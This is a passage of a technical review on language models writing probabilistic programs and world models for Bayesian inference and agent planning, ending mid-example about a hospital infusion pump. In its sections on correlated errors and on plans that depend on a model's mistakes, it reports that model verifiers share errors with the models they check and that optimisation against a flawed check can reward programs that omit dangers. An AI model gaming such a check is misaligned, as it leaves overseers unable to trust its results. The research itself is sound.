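In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) studied a text game in which an agent grows plants with water and feeds them to animals. One copy of Phi-3-mini, a small open model, wrote hypotheses about the game in plain language. Another copy read the hypotheses, the current state and the agent's action, and the probability it gave to the text that actually came next served as the likelihood. The system always kept a revised set of hypotheses if it raised the total log probability of the latest events, and kept one that lowered the total by *d* nats with probability *e*^(−*d*).

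The table shows how often Phi-3-mini ranked the true next state among its top three, out of the states the game allowed. The hypotheses came from runs whose data had the same mix of events as the test. For the last two columns, the researchers changed the wording of the game's observations but not its rules.

| Event | No hypotheses | With hypotheses | With hypotheses, new wording | Fine-tuned model, new wording |
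|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving onto an object | 82% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Picking up one object | 100% | 94% | 46% | 24% |
| Holding two objects | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 94% | 0% | 7% |
| Growing a small animal | 0% | 25% | 0% | 21% |
| Growing a large animal | 0% | 46% | 0% | 67% |

The hypotheses helped a lot with growing things, but the new wording eliminated those gains. The researchers had trained a version of Phi-3-mini directly on the game's events. It scored 100% throughout with the original wording and kept some of its ability with the new wording.

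The hypotheses often contained copied examples of events. For a plant-growing event, they also raised the probability of every possible next state, including the wrong ones. Much of the higher likelihood therefore seems to have come from showing Phi-3-mini how the game phrases its sentences. A hypothesis scores well in this design if it helps one particular language model predict text, even if it describes the game incorrectly. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted theories that improve predictions, not necessarily correct ones.

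Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a language model's probabilities in a shopping assistant that asks customers questions to find the product they want from a finite list. For each product, the language model estimates how likely a customer who wants it would be to give a particular answer. The Bayesian update over the list is exact, and the assistant asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It asked more informative questions than a language model prompted directly and was more likely to find the preferred product. But the information gain is calculated from the language model's own probabilities, so it doesn't independently measure how useful a question is.

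Exact updating does not correct a bad likelihood. Suppose ten shampoos start with equal weights and five of them are fragrance-free. A customer who wants one of those five asks for no fragrance. The language model puts the probability of this request at 0.9 if the customer wants a fragrance-free shampoo and 0.05 if they want a scented one. Updating raises the weight of the customer's shampoo from 10% to 19%. But if the language model mistakes only that shampoo for a scented one, the same update lowers the shampoo's weight to 1.3%.

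A cut-off can make a language model's misjudgement worse. In an animal-guessing game in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model scores how well each animal fits all the answers so far, and the system drops any animal that scores below 0.2. One wrong score can remove the right animal.

### Probabilities for a graphical model

A graphical model is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities attached to each. In *BayesAgent*, by Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024), a language model supplies all of these. It names hidden variables, such as whether a search result is relevant to the question, and states their probabilities and those of the possible answers. The system asks for several responses and combines them numerically:

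probability of answer *k* = (*n*ₖ + λ*p*ₖ)/(*n* + λ).

Here *n*ₖ is the number of the *n* responses that chose answer *k*, *p*ₖ is the probability the language model stated for it, and λ is a weight that the researchers fit to questions with known answers.

With Llama-3-8B and three responses per question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.05 percentage points on a benchmark of 4,241 science questions, compared with 8.65 points for a baseline that combined stated confidence with agreement between responses. The gap was already 1.67 points without the formula, so most of the improvement came from the prompts. Accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 86.4%.

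The formula treats the responses as independent observations, although they all come from one language model. If the model makes an error, all three responses may repeat it. With λ = 3 and a stated probability of 0.9, the formula then assigns a combined probability of 0.95 to the wrong answer. Fitting λ to known answers can correct overconfidence on average, but it can't identify the questions on which the language model is confidently wrong.

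The method did less well with misleading evidence. The researchers shuffled the explanations accompanying 603 questions about pictures so that they no longer matched. One hidden variable flagged 87% of the mismatches, but also 22% of the explanations in an unshuffled set. The confidence gap with shuffled explanations was 9.85 points, only slightly better than the baseline's 11.75.

### Priors from a sentence

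In *LLM-BI*, Yongchao Huang (2025) had Gemini 2.5 turn a user's beliefs about a straight-line relationship into priors. In a second experiment, Gemini also wrote the likelihood. PyMC did the inference in both experiments. The data were 100 simulated points with a true slope of 1.8. The estimated slope was 1.829 with the language model's priors and 1.827 with wide priors Huang set by hand.

Huang concludes that a language model can reliably turn beliefs into priors. But he also notes that 100 data points are enough to overwhelm most reasonable priors, so this experiment could hardly have exposed a poor one. The choice of prior would still matter if a system were comparing programs, because by a rough calculation the language model's narrower priors raise the marginal likelihood about 800-fold.

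Priors influence estimates more when data are scarce, and a language model's knowledge can help in those cases. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports that, with 20 observations from a diabetes dataset, priors centred on a language model's estimates gave a prediction error of 0.850. Keeping only the direction of each estimated effect, and giving them all the same size, raised the error to 0.884, so the language model's guesses about size contained some useful information. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) describes a numerical check, which simulates data from the proposed prior to see whether the real data would be surprising.

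### Choosing what to test

A language model can also suggest which features of the data a posterior predictive check should test. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a program and a description of its data, but not the data themselves, and asked for 24 test statistics written as Python functions. The system does the rest numerically, running a posterior predictive check with each statistic and multiplying each tail probability by the number of tests. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of a false alarm from growing with the number of tests. Without it, 24 independent tests at the 1% level would reject a correct program 21% of the time.

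In simulated cases, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and the tailored statistics caught more planted errors than the mean and variance. One program for radon levels in houses left out the floor where the measurement was taken. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five were statistically significant, and four of those correctly identified the missing floor variable. A language model that criticised the fit without any tests made generic suggestions, which led to revisions with irrelevant variables.

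On real datasets, the best revision beat the original human-written program by more than two standard errors 82% of the time, though choosing the best of many revisions inflates that figure.

This is safer than asking a language model for a likelihood, because a criticism has to pass a numerical test. A badly chosen statistic will usually just miss an error. However, the programs in these experiments came from human experts or had flaws that the researchers planted, so the results do not show whether a language model would test an assumption that it had itself made implicitly.

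*AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model examine the data directly. One agent runs Python code on the data and the fitted posteriors, makes plots and reports what the current programs miss. Another agent uses the report to write new Stan programs. Stan's sampling and the leave-one-out score that selects the winning program are still computed numerically.

The selected programs scored higher than expert programs on four of five datasets. The largest lead was 734 nats, on 12,573 radon measurements. About 2% of the floor entries there are 9, apparently a code for a missing value. The expert program treats the code as a real ninth floor, while AgentBayes gave each code its own effect. When the researchers removed the agent that explores the data, the system missed the code and its score fell by 286 nats. A general-purpose test could easily have missed the problem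 too, since a lead of 734 nats is only 0.06 nats per measurement, well within Xu and colleagues' tolerance of 0.15.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Using a different language model as the verifier is of limited help, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

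Later evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

These figures cover only cases in which both models are wrong. Suppose the verifier also fails on 60% of the questions the proposer gets wrong. It would then make the same mistake as the proposer on 36% of those questions at the rate Kim and colleagues found, and on 52% at the rate on Colombian law. Accepted errors would make up 8.5% or 11.4% of outputs in the opening example. Assuming that the verifier shares half of the proposer's mistakes is therefore plausible.

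Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both error rates at 20%, the probability that both errors occur together is 4% if they are independent and 9.8% if their correlation is 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this probability only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

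Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, among 15 open models whose verdicts they read from internal activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Choosing a more accurate verifier therefore matters more than choosing one from another company. The models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

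Gorbett and colleagues also use contradictions to expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, neither contradicts itself and the check misses the error.

### Do the stated probabilities make sense?

Bayesian updating requires probabilities that are consistent with one another. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, 0.9 to the source's claim being true if the source is careful, and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models for such probabilities in separate conversations and compared their direct answers for the overall probability with the calculated ones.

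GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 within 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points near a probability of 50%. Asking again and averaging the answers would not remove them.

Coherent answers can be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the exact probabilities about four times as much as from its own calculated answers. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign, because each model's least consistent answers were also less accurate. Breaking a question into parts, as BayesAgent does, did not reliably help. Where Gemini's direct and calculated answers clearly disagreed, the calculated one was usually closer to the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct one was more accurate on average.

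How a system obtains the probabilities also matters. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.12 when the model wrote out the probabilities and by 0.29 when the researchers read them from its first output token.

Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, also varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared difference between their stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five did worse than honest guessing. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time.

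Such overconfidence compounds when a verifier multiplies probabilities. A confidence of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, while being right 82% of the time means odds of about 4.6 to 1. A verifier that used the stated odds would overweight each piece of evidence by a factor of about 11, and three independent pieces together by a factor of about 1,200.

### A good answer to the wrong question

A language model also translates the user's question into a program, and the data cannot show whether that translation is correct. In Huang's experiment, the user wrote "I strongly believe it's positive" about the slope. Gemini chose a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a 2.3% chance of a negative slope. In another run, it chose a distribution that rules out negative slopes. Both are reasonable readings, but only the user can say which one they meant.

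A larger mistake is to model the wrong quantity. Suppose a shop owner asks how many umbrellas customers want on a rainy day. The shop stocks 20, and its records show that all 20 sell whenever it rains. A program that predicts sales of 20 fits the records perfectly and passes every predictive check on new rainy days. But the owner asked about demand, which might be 35. A program in which demand is 35 and sales stop at 20 gives the records the same probability. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the two programs, but stocking 40 umbrellas on one rainy day would.

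A second language model could compare the program with the question, but it too might read "sales" as "demand". Without its data-exploring agent, AgentBayes took floor code 1 to mean the basement, but the basement's code is 0. If a program estimates a separate effect for each code, swapping the labels leaves its predictions and score unchanged, but people reading the results would draw the wrong conclusion about basements.

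### Where nobody can write the likelihood

Despite these problems, a language model may be the only practical way to build some checks. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used one for the shopping assistant because no Python function can generally decide whether a shampoo matches what a customer said. A Python function also can't generally judge whether a search result is relevant or whether an explanation fits a picture. A hand-written likelihood would have to leave out most of this information.

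Real outcomes can still provide an independent test. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model makes predictions from hypotheses written in plain language. The system then calculates the likelihood by comparing those predictions with correct labels, so a hypothesis loses weight if the language model misapplies it. The method needs labelled examples, which many problems lack. A shop could collect some by recording what customers tell the assistant and what they eventually buy, then comparing the customers' answers with the probabilities the language model had assigned to those answers.

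## How do these errors affect agents that plan and act?

An agent that plans needs a *world model*, a program or learned model that predicts what happens when the agent acts. If a language model writes the world model as code, the errors described so far lead to wrong actions. For example, if the program leaves out a wall, the agent may try to walk through it.

A typical system works in four steps:

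1. **Collect.** The system records transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. **Write.** The language model receives some of the transitions, often with a description of the task. It writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a distribution over next states.
3. **Score.** The system runs the function on the recorded transitions, and the language model revises it where it fails.
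4. **Plan.** A planner simulates many sequences of actions in the accepted program. The agent carries out the beginning of the best one, observes the result and plans again.

WorldCoder, from 2024, was an early system of this kind, with one Python program for the whole environment.

Simulating in code can work much better than asking a language model to predict what will happen. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that looked three steps ahead in a program that matched the environment exactly scored 7.5, the same as a planner that used the environment itself. A simple rule with no world model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states, the planner scored 0.0. The comparison is not quite even, because slow predictions limited that planner to looking two steps ahead, and it treated unreadable replies as if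 nothing had happened.

### Planning with hidden information

Agents often can't see the full state of their environment. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes such a task. It has a set of states *s*, actions *a* and observations *o*, together with:

- a transition model, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state
- an observation model, *Z*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), which gives the probability of each observation in the new state
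- a reward, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it could be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

In a textbook example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger's growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start, one growl from the left gives a probability of 0.85 that it is there. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

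In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write POMDP models. Their system, POMDP Coder, uses four short programs in the probabilistic language Pyro, one each for the starting state, transitions, observations and reward. It begins with ten human demonstrations, which don't have to be good. It also receives the true states after each episode, which are easy to get in a simulator but may require extra cameras or human labelling elsewhere.

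POMDP Coder scores each program by its *coverage*, the share of recorded outcomes *y*ᵢ that the program considers possible in the recorded situations *x*ᵢ:

coverage = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ 1[*P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) > 0].

The term in brackets is 1 if the probability is above zero and 0 otherwise. Pyro can't generally calculate whether an outcome is possible, so the system runs the program repeatedly and counts an outcome as impossible if it never appears.

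If coverage is incomplete, the language model receives up to five situations in which the program never produced what actually happened, along with what it produced instead. The model can make up to 25 revisions. Programs with high coverage are more likely to be chosen for revision, but those with lower coverage can also be chosen. The agent then plans with the best programs, representing its belief with particles. After each episode, the system adds the new data and repairs any program that no longer covers them.

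Coverage is a much weaker score than marginal likelihood because it tests whether the program allows an outcome, not how probable the outcome is. A tiger program in which listening is 99% accurate gets the same coverage as the correct one, in which it is 85% accurate. In the usual version of the problem, finding the treasure earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one growl, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 points under the 99% program. The true value is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should have listened again.

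Curtis and colleagues also tried scores that compare whole distributions, but these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less useful feedback. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards overly broad distributions, which make the agent search less efficiently.

### Perfect scores and a walk into lava

The researchers tested POMDP Coder on the tiger problem, on a standard problem in which a rover decides which rocks to sample, and on five small grid worlds. In the grid worlds, the agent had to reach a green square. Some required it to cross a gap in a column of lava, unlock a door with a key or search several rooms. Each test had five learning runs of ten episodes.

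POMDP Coder matched or beat every baseline on all seven tasks. The baseline that copied the demonstrated actions and the one that estimated probabilities from simple counts both failed in situations the demonstrations did not include. A language model that chose actions directly often got stuck in loops, for example by repeatedly moving into an obstacle, even though its examples included such collisions.

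One restricted version of POMDP Coder learned only from demonstrations, and its agent walked into lava because its programs did not include the fact that lava kills. The transition and reward programs learned from the demonstrations still had a coverage of 1.00 on both training and test data for the lava task. The test data came from the same ten demonstrations, so they could not reveal a danger that the demonstrations left out.

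The other version learned only from its own experience. In the key task, random actions rarely unlocked the door. If the agent never used the key, its program had no rule for unlocking, so the planner had no basis for trying the key.

Coverage did reveal some problems. For the key task, the program for starting states covered 88% of the training cases but only 24% of the test cases.

Curtis and colleagues also used POMDP Coder on a Spot robot that had to find an apple. From ten demonstrations, the system learned that the apple was always on a certain kind of furniture, such as a cabinet. The robot found it more efficiently than a robot that initially considered every location equally likely. But the narrower belief helps only if the pattern continues. If somebody left the apple on a chair, a program that allowed only cabinets would never produce a particle with the apple in the right place.

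### Small programs for Atari games

Writing one program for a complicated environment is difficult, so Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combined hundreds of small ones. Each program, called an expert, covers one regularity, such as how pressing "left" changes the player's speed on a platform. The combined prediction is a weighted product:

*p*(next observation) ∝ Πᵢ *p*ᵢ(next observation)^θᵢ.

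Suppose one expert gives a speed of −2 a probability of 0.9 and a speed of 0 a probability of 0.1, with a weight θ of 1. Another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, with a weight of 0.5. The product, rescaled to sum to one, gives −2 a probability of 0.82, so the second expert lowers it only slightly from 0.9. An expert that doesn't apply to the situation gives every value the same probability, which leaves the rescaled product unchanged.

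The language model, GPT-4o from August 2024, writes the experts as ordinary Python. Fixed code turns them into distributions, fits their weights to the data and removes experts with weights near zero. It also rescales the product so that its probabilities sum to one, so an expert can't get a higher score from probabilities that add up to more than one.

PoE-World received a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each of two Atari games, then up to 3,000 steps of practice. The table compares it with WorldCoder, which used the same planner, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected the first key.

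| Method | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less data than PPO but still lost at Pong. The score of 100 is also less consistent than it looks, because the researchers ran the planner three times on each world model and five of the nine attempts reached the key.

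WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had over 4,000. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map, so a planner could find routes to the key that were impossible in the actual game.

### Programs for board and card games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in English and records of a few games played at random. The language model translated these into a program that lists the legal moves, updates the state and determines who has won. The system turned every recorded transition into a test and requested revisions until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, then chose moves by simulating many possible continuations.

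The resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model in 2025, chose its moves directly. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have remembered their rules.

Five of the games had hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. For these, the language model also wrote an inference function that guesses what is hidden. The test checks whether the guess would have produced what the player saw, but not whether the function makes each guess with the right probability. A poker function that always guesses the weakest hand the opponent could hold would pass, and a planner that relied on it would bet too much. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that knowing which hidden states are possible helps a lot, because there are usually few of them.

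### Fitting the constants separately

The language models in those systems write a program's numbers as well as its structure. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) divides this work, much as the equation-discovery systems do. A language model proposes six programs with different mechanisms, and an optimiser fits up to twelve constants in each. The system keeps the program that predicts five steps in a row with the lowest error on held-out data.

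If that program is not good enough, the language model can revise it over four rounds. For these revisions, it receives physical limits and shapes measured from the data, along with a collision simulator that it wrote and debugged earlier.

Bai and Xiong compared the system with six earlier methods on four simulated tasks: moving a point between two rooms, reaching a target with a two-link arm, moving a cube, and pushing a T-shaped block. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on each task and the average over all four, with Qwen3.5 as the language model. In the first row, the world model predicts that nothing ever changes.

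| World model | Two rooms | Arm | Cube | T-block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 | 16.4 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| WorldCoder | 95.2 | 49.6 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| PoE-World | 21.6 | 29.6 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| POMDP Coder | 95.2 | 12.8 | 66.4 | 23.2 | 49.4 |
| Code world models for games | 95.2 | 41.2 | 63.6 | 21.2 | 55.3 |
| VisualPatchWorld, first program | 94.0 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
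| VisualPatchWorld, revised | 94.4 | 100.0 | 80.8 | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| True simulator | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

The figures for the earlier methods are not a fair test of the original systems, because Bai and Xiong reimplemented them without parts that did not fit the setting, such as online exploration and hidden-state inference, and gave them fewer training episodes. The cube results also need careful interpretation because, as the "no change" row shows, the planner's default action succeeds 69% of the time without any useful prediction.

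The main advantage on the arm task came from having the right mechanism among the proposals. Qwen3.5 proposed that the joint angles determine the fingertip's position. Qwen3-Coder never proposed this, and its success rate stayed at 16.4%, the same as with no world model. Its success rate rose to 84.4% when the prompt included a list of 24 general mechanisms that Qwen3-Coder had written before seeing the task.

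The T-block task shows how much a missing test can lower the success rate. With a collision simulator that passed seven physics tests, the success rate was 53.1%. The simulator rotated objects about the wrong point and ignored some pushes. After Bai and Xiong noticed these errors and added a test for each, a simulator that passed all nine tests raised the success rate to 83.1%. Adding the correct law for the pusher's movement raised it to 92.3%.

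### Small errors over many steps

A planner feeds each prediction back into the program to get the next one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all 50 steps are correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 95% per step, the figure is 8%.

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) applies this calculation to plans of ten steps. A language-model agent made an average of 3.1 wrong predictions per plan, which implies a 97.8% chance of at least one. Combining the agent with a trained world model reduced the average to 1.3 and the chance to 75.3%. Both percentages assume independent errors, and neither measures how often whole plans failed. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4o-mini, both systems completed every task, although 17.6% of the agent's predicted states and 3.5% of the combined system's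 were wrong.

Wrong predictions don't always spoil a plan. PoE-World predicted the next frame of Montezuma's Revenge exactly right only 31% of the time, yet its agent often reached the key, which takes at least 100 actions. A prediction that is a few pixels off can still be good enough, and the agent can correct its course by replanning.

The environment also determines whether errors grow. After 50 steps, an error of one millimetre reaches about 117 millimetres if it grows by 10% at each step, but practically disappears if it shrinks by 10% at each step.

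Bai and Xiong measured this growth on the T-block task. After 25 simulated steps, three programs from an earlier version of their revision method were off by 4.0 to 21.7 pixels in predicting the block's position, compared with 0.1 pixels for a handwritten program. The three programs still succeeded 80% of the time on average, probably because the planner started again from the block's real position after every five actions.

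Some of these programs had errors that partly cancelled out. They used the wrong law for the pusher, and the fitted constants compensated with physically impossible values, including negative friction. When Bai and Xiong supplied the correct pusher law and changed nothing else, the success rate dropped to 52%. Correcting one error in a world model can therefore make the model worse.

### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

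A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward favours plans whose reward the program overestimates, just as picking the best of many noisy scores favours scores that are too high. The problem is worse if the planner also prefers short plans. For example, if the program wrongly lets the agent walk through walls, a route through a wall is usually shorter than a route around it.

In the arm task, two runs of VisualPatchWorld produced programs with the same law and nearly the same constants. One program stopped the elbow at 2.77 radians, close to the true limit of 2.79, and the other had no limit. Without a limit, the planner can choose an angle that puts the simulated fingertip on the target but that the real arm cannot reach. Adding the limit to the second program raised its success rate to 100%, and removing it from the first lowered its rate to 82.8%.

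The error on held-out data hardly changed, because the recorded movements rarely came near the limit. The planner for this task looked only one step ahead, so errors did not compound.

The program with the lowest prediction error may not be the one that succeeds most often. One version of the revision procedure produced the arm program with the lowest held-out error, but that program succeeded only 77.2% of the time, while another with a higher error succeeded 98.4% of the time. Held-out error helped separate broken programs from working ones, but among eleven working arm programs, its rank correlation with success was only −0.15, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

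A better test is to push the program towards the states a planner might choose. Bai and Xiong simulated ten steps of extreme actions from 40 recorded states and checked whether the elbow went past its limit. This test separated the programs that succeeded at least 98% of the time from those that succeeded 77% to 86% of the time.

Ruling out impossible states may also help. PoE-World learned constraints such as requiring the player's feet to line up with the surface they stand on. With these constraints, five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge succeeded, compared with two of nine without them. Prediction accuracy barely changed (31% and 30%). Nine attempts are too few to rule out chance. If the agent can't make a move that the program predicted was possible, PoE-World's planner removes that move and looks for another route.

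### States the data never reached

The lava and elbow errors went undetected because the test data came from the wrong states. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured this problem by adding a rule to a small chess-like game: if a game lasts 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decides about half of the games between competent players, but only 2.5% of games played at random.

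A program without this rule can score 100% on a test of random games. Aguilar Martín had a planner use such a program against an opponent that used the correct rules. Over 2,400 games, the planner won 40.4%, counting draws as half a win. A planner with the correct rules won 49.5% against the same opponent. The incomplete program was wrong on fewer than 1% of the states the planner visited.

He then had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from rules that left out the extra one. Nine passed the test, all in runs where the missing rule happened not to decide any of the random games. They won 34.5% of their games, about 15 percentage points less than a player with the correct rules.

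The expected harm follows a simple formula. If a random game reveals the rule with probability *r*, and the test uses *N* games, then

expected harm = (cost of not having the rule) × (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If the rule matters in 2.5% of random games (*r* = 0.025), a test of 40 games has a 36% chance of missing it. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 117 games, or about 3,000 for a rule that matters in one random game in 1,000.

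More data exposed the error but did not lead to a correct program. When the sample included a game decided by the missing rule, the program failed the test, but GPT-5.4-mini did not work out the rule within five revisions. Larger models and more carefully chosen examples did not solve this either. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models translated rules they were given and did not infer new ones. His tests used the GPT-5 family, so later models may do better.

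The problem did not appear in every game. In several small games with complete rules, programs that passed the random test were also correct on the states that competent players visited. He checked a noughts and crosses program against all 5,478 reachable states and found no relevant mistakes.

Testing on the planner's own games finds errors more efficiently than adding random games. Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information and a deliberately wrong inference function. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a player that used it lost every game. Replacing one random game with a game played by a competent planner produced four mismatches, enough to reject the function. That planner used a correct version of the game, which a real agent would not have. The agent could instead act in the world and compare the results with its predictions, but the first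 mistake might do serious harm.

Real recordings are uneven in the same way. In Bai and Xiong's two-room task, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touched the wall, and 43 of 48 candidate programs let the agent pass through it. Programs that ignored the wall still succeeded about 94% of the time. On the T-block task, 87% of recorded contacts were with the bottom bar, but pushes on the sides turned the block. Giving each face equal weight in the score raised the success rate from 46% to 80%.

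### Opening boxes without learning the rule

An agent can succeed at a task even if its world model is wrong. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, studied this with a puzzle that researchers had previously given to 100 children aged seven to ten. The children had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. A teacher had told them that the colours of the key and box should match, but the number on the key actually had to match the number of shapes on the box. The locks were also unreliable, so the right key sometimes failed. Although 66% of the children opened every box, only 15% of all the children could then apply the true rule to new boxes.

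Unreliable evidence makes it risky to reject a rule after one failure. Suppose two rules have equal weight, only the true one predicts that a certain key will open a box, and the key fails. If the agent treats keys as perfectly reliable, the true rule's weight falls to zero. If it assumes that the right key works 70% of the time, the weight falls to 0.5 × 0.3/(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23, and later successes can restore it. Qin and colleagues found that a model that tolerated such failures and could generate new rules during the task fitted the children's progress better than versions that lacked either ability.

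In other agents, a language model wrote each rule as a short Python function. Each agent kept either one or ten rules as particles and tried the key and box it expected to be most informative. In one run, GPT-5.2 found the number rule, but the correct key stuck when the agent tried it. The agent kept the rule, tried the key again two attempts later and opened the box.

Like the children, the agents could open all the boxes without finding the rule, and this happened more often when the keys were unreliable and some information was hidden. One final program matched keys to boxes by number if the key had a number and by colour if it didn't. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the true rule, even with full information. A language model that chose keys without writing a rule opened all the boxes in fewer than 15 attempts when the keys were reliable.

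Once an agent succeeds, it may also stop collecting the evidence that would expose a wrong rule. In this puzzle, the agent stopped when the last box opened. The wrong rule would cause trouble only on a new set of boxes.

### Adding formal checks

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes checking world models with formal methods while the agent learns. A language model would write the world model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems. A *model checker*, software that analyses every possible course of events in the world model, would then test it against a requirement such as "deliver the package and never collide with anyone". If the world model failed the requirement, the model checker could return a counterexample for the language model to use in its next revision.

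This safeguard could catch a plan that the world model predicts is unsafe, but not a danger that the world model leaves out. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Because the data contain no forklifts there, its world model predicts that the route is safe. He therefore proposes a second safeguard, which would estimate how reliable the world model is in each area and mark poorly explored routes as uncertified.

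If a robot has used a shortcut five times without a collision, a 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per trip is still 45%. After 500 safe trips, it is 0.6%. A cautious planner could use such limits, which account for the number of observations, instead of the single most likely estimate. A related method that Delgrange discusses, called safe policy improvement, accepts a new way of acting only if it does at least as well as the old one under every world model consistent with the data. This makes the planner less likely to choose plans that depend on one model's mistakes, but existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale well.

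Delgrange also suggests training the language model with the model checker's verdict as a reward. That could recreate the problem of optimising against a score, because a program that omits forklifts is easier to prove safe than one that includes them. The reward would also have to depend on real observations.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. The unsolved problems it lists include inconsistent programs, the time repeated verification takes, and errors that grow as the specification drifts from what people intended.

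## Does an explicit probabilistic model make an agent easier to audit?

An agent with a wrong world model will eventually do something that needs explaining, and an auditor will have to work out what it did, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. An explicit probabilistic model helps with one part of this work, because the auditor can read the agent's assumptions and rerun the calculation. But the auditor cannot tell from the model whether the agent acted on that calculation, and there is some evidence that people who can see how a model works are worse at noticing its mistakes.

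Imagine a hospital agent that sets the rate at which a pump delivers an antibiotic. A language model reads the patient's notes and writes a probabilistic program. The main unknown is the patient's clearance, which is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour. The steady level of the drug in the blood equals the infusion rate divided by the clearance. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that after two blood tests the posterior allows only three values:

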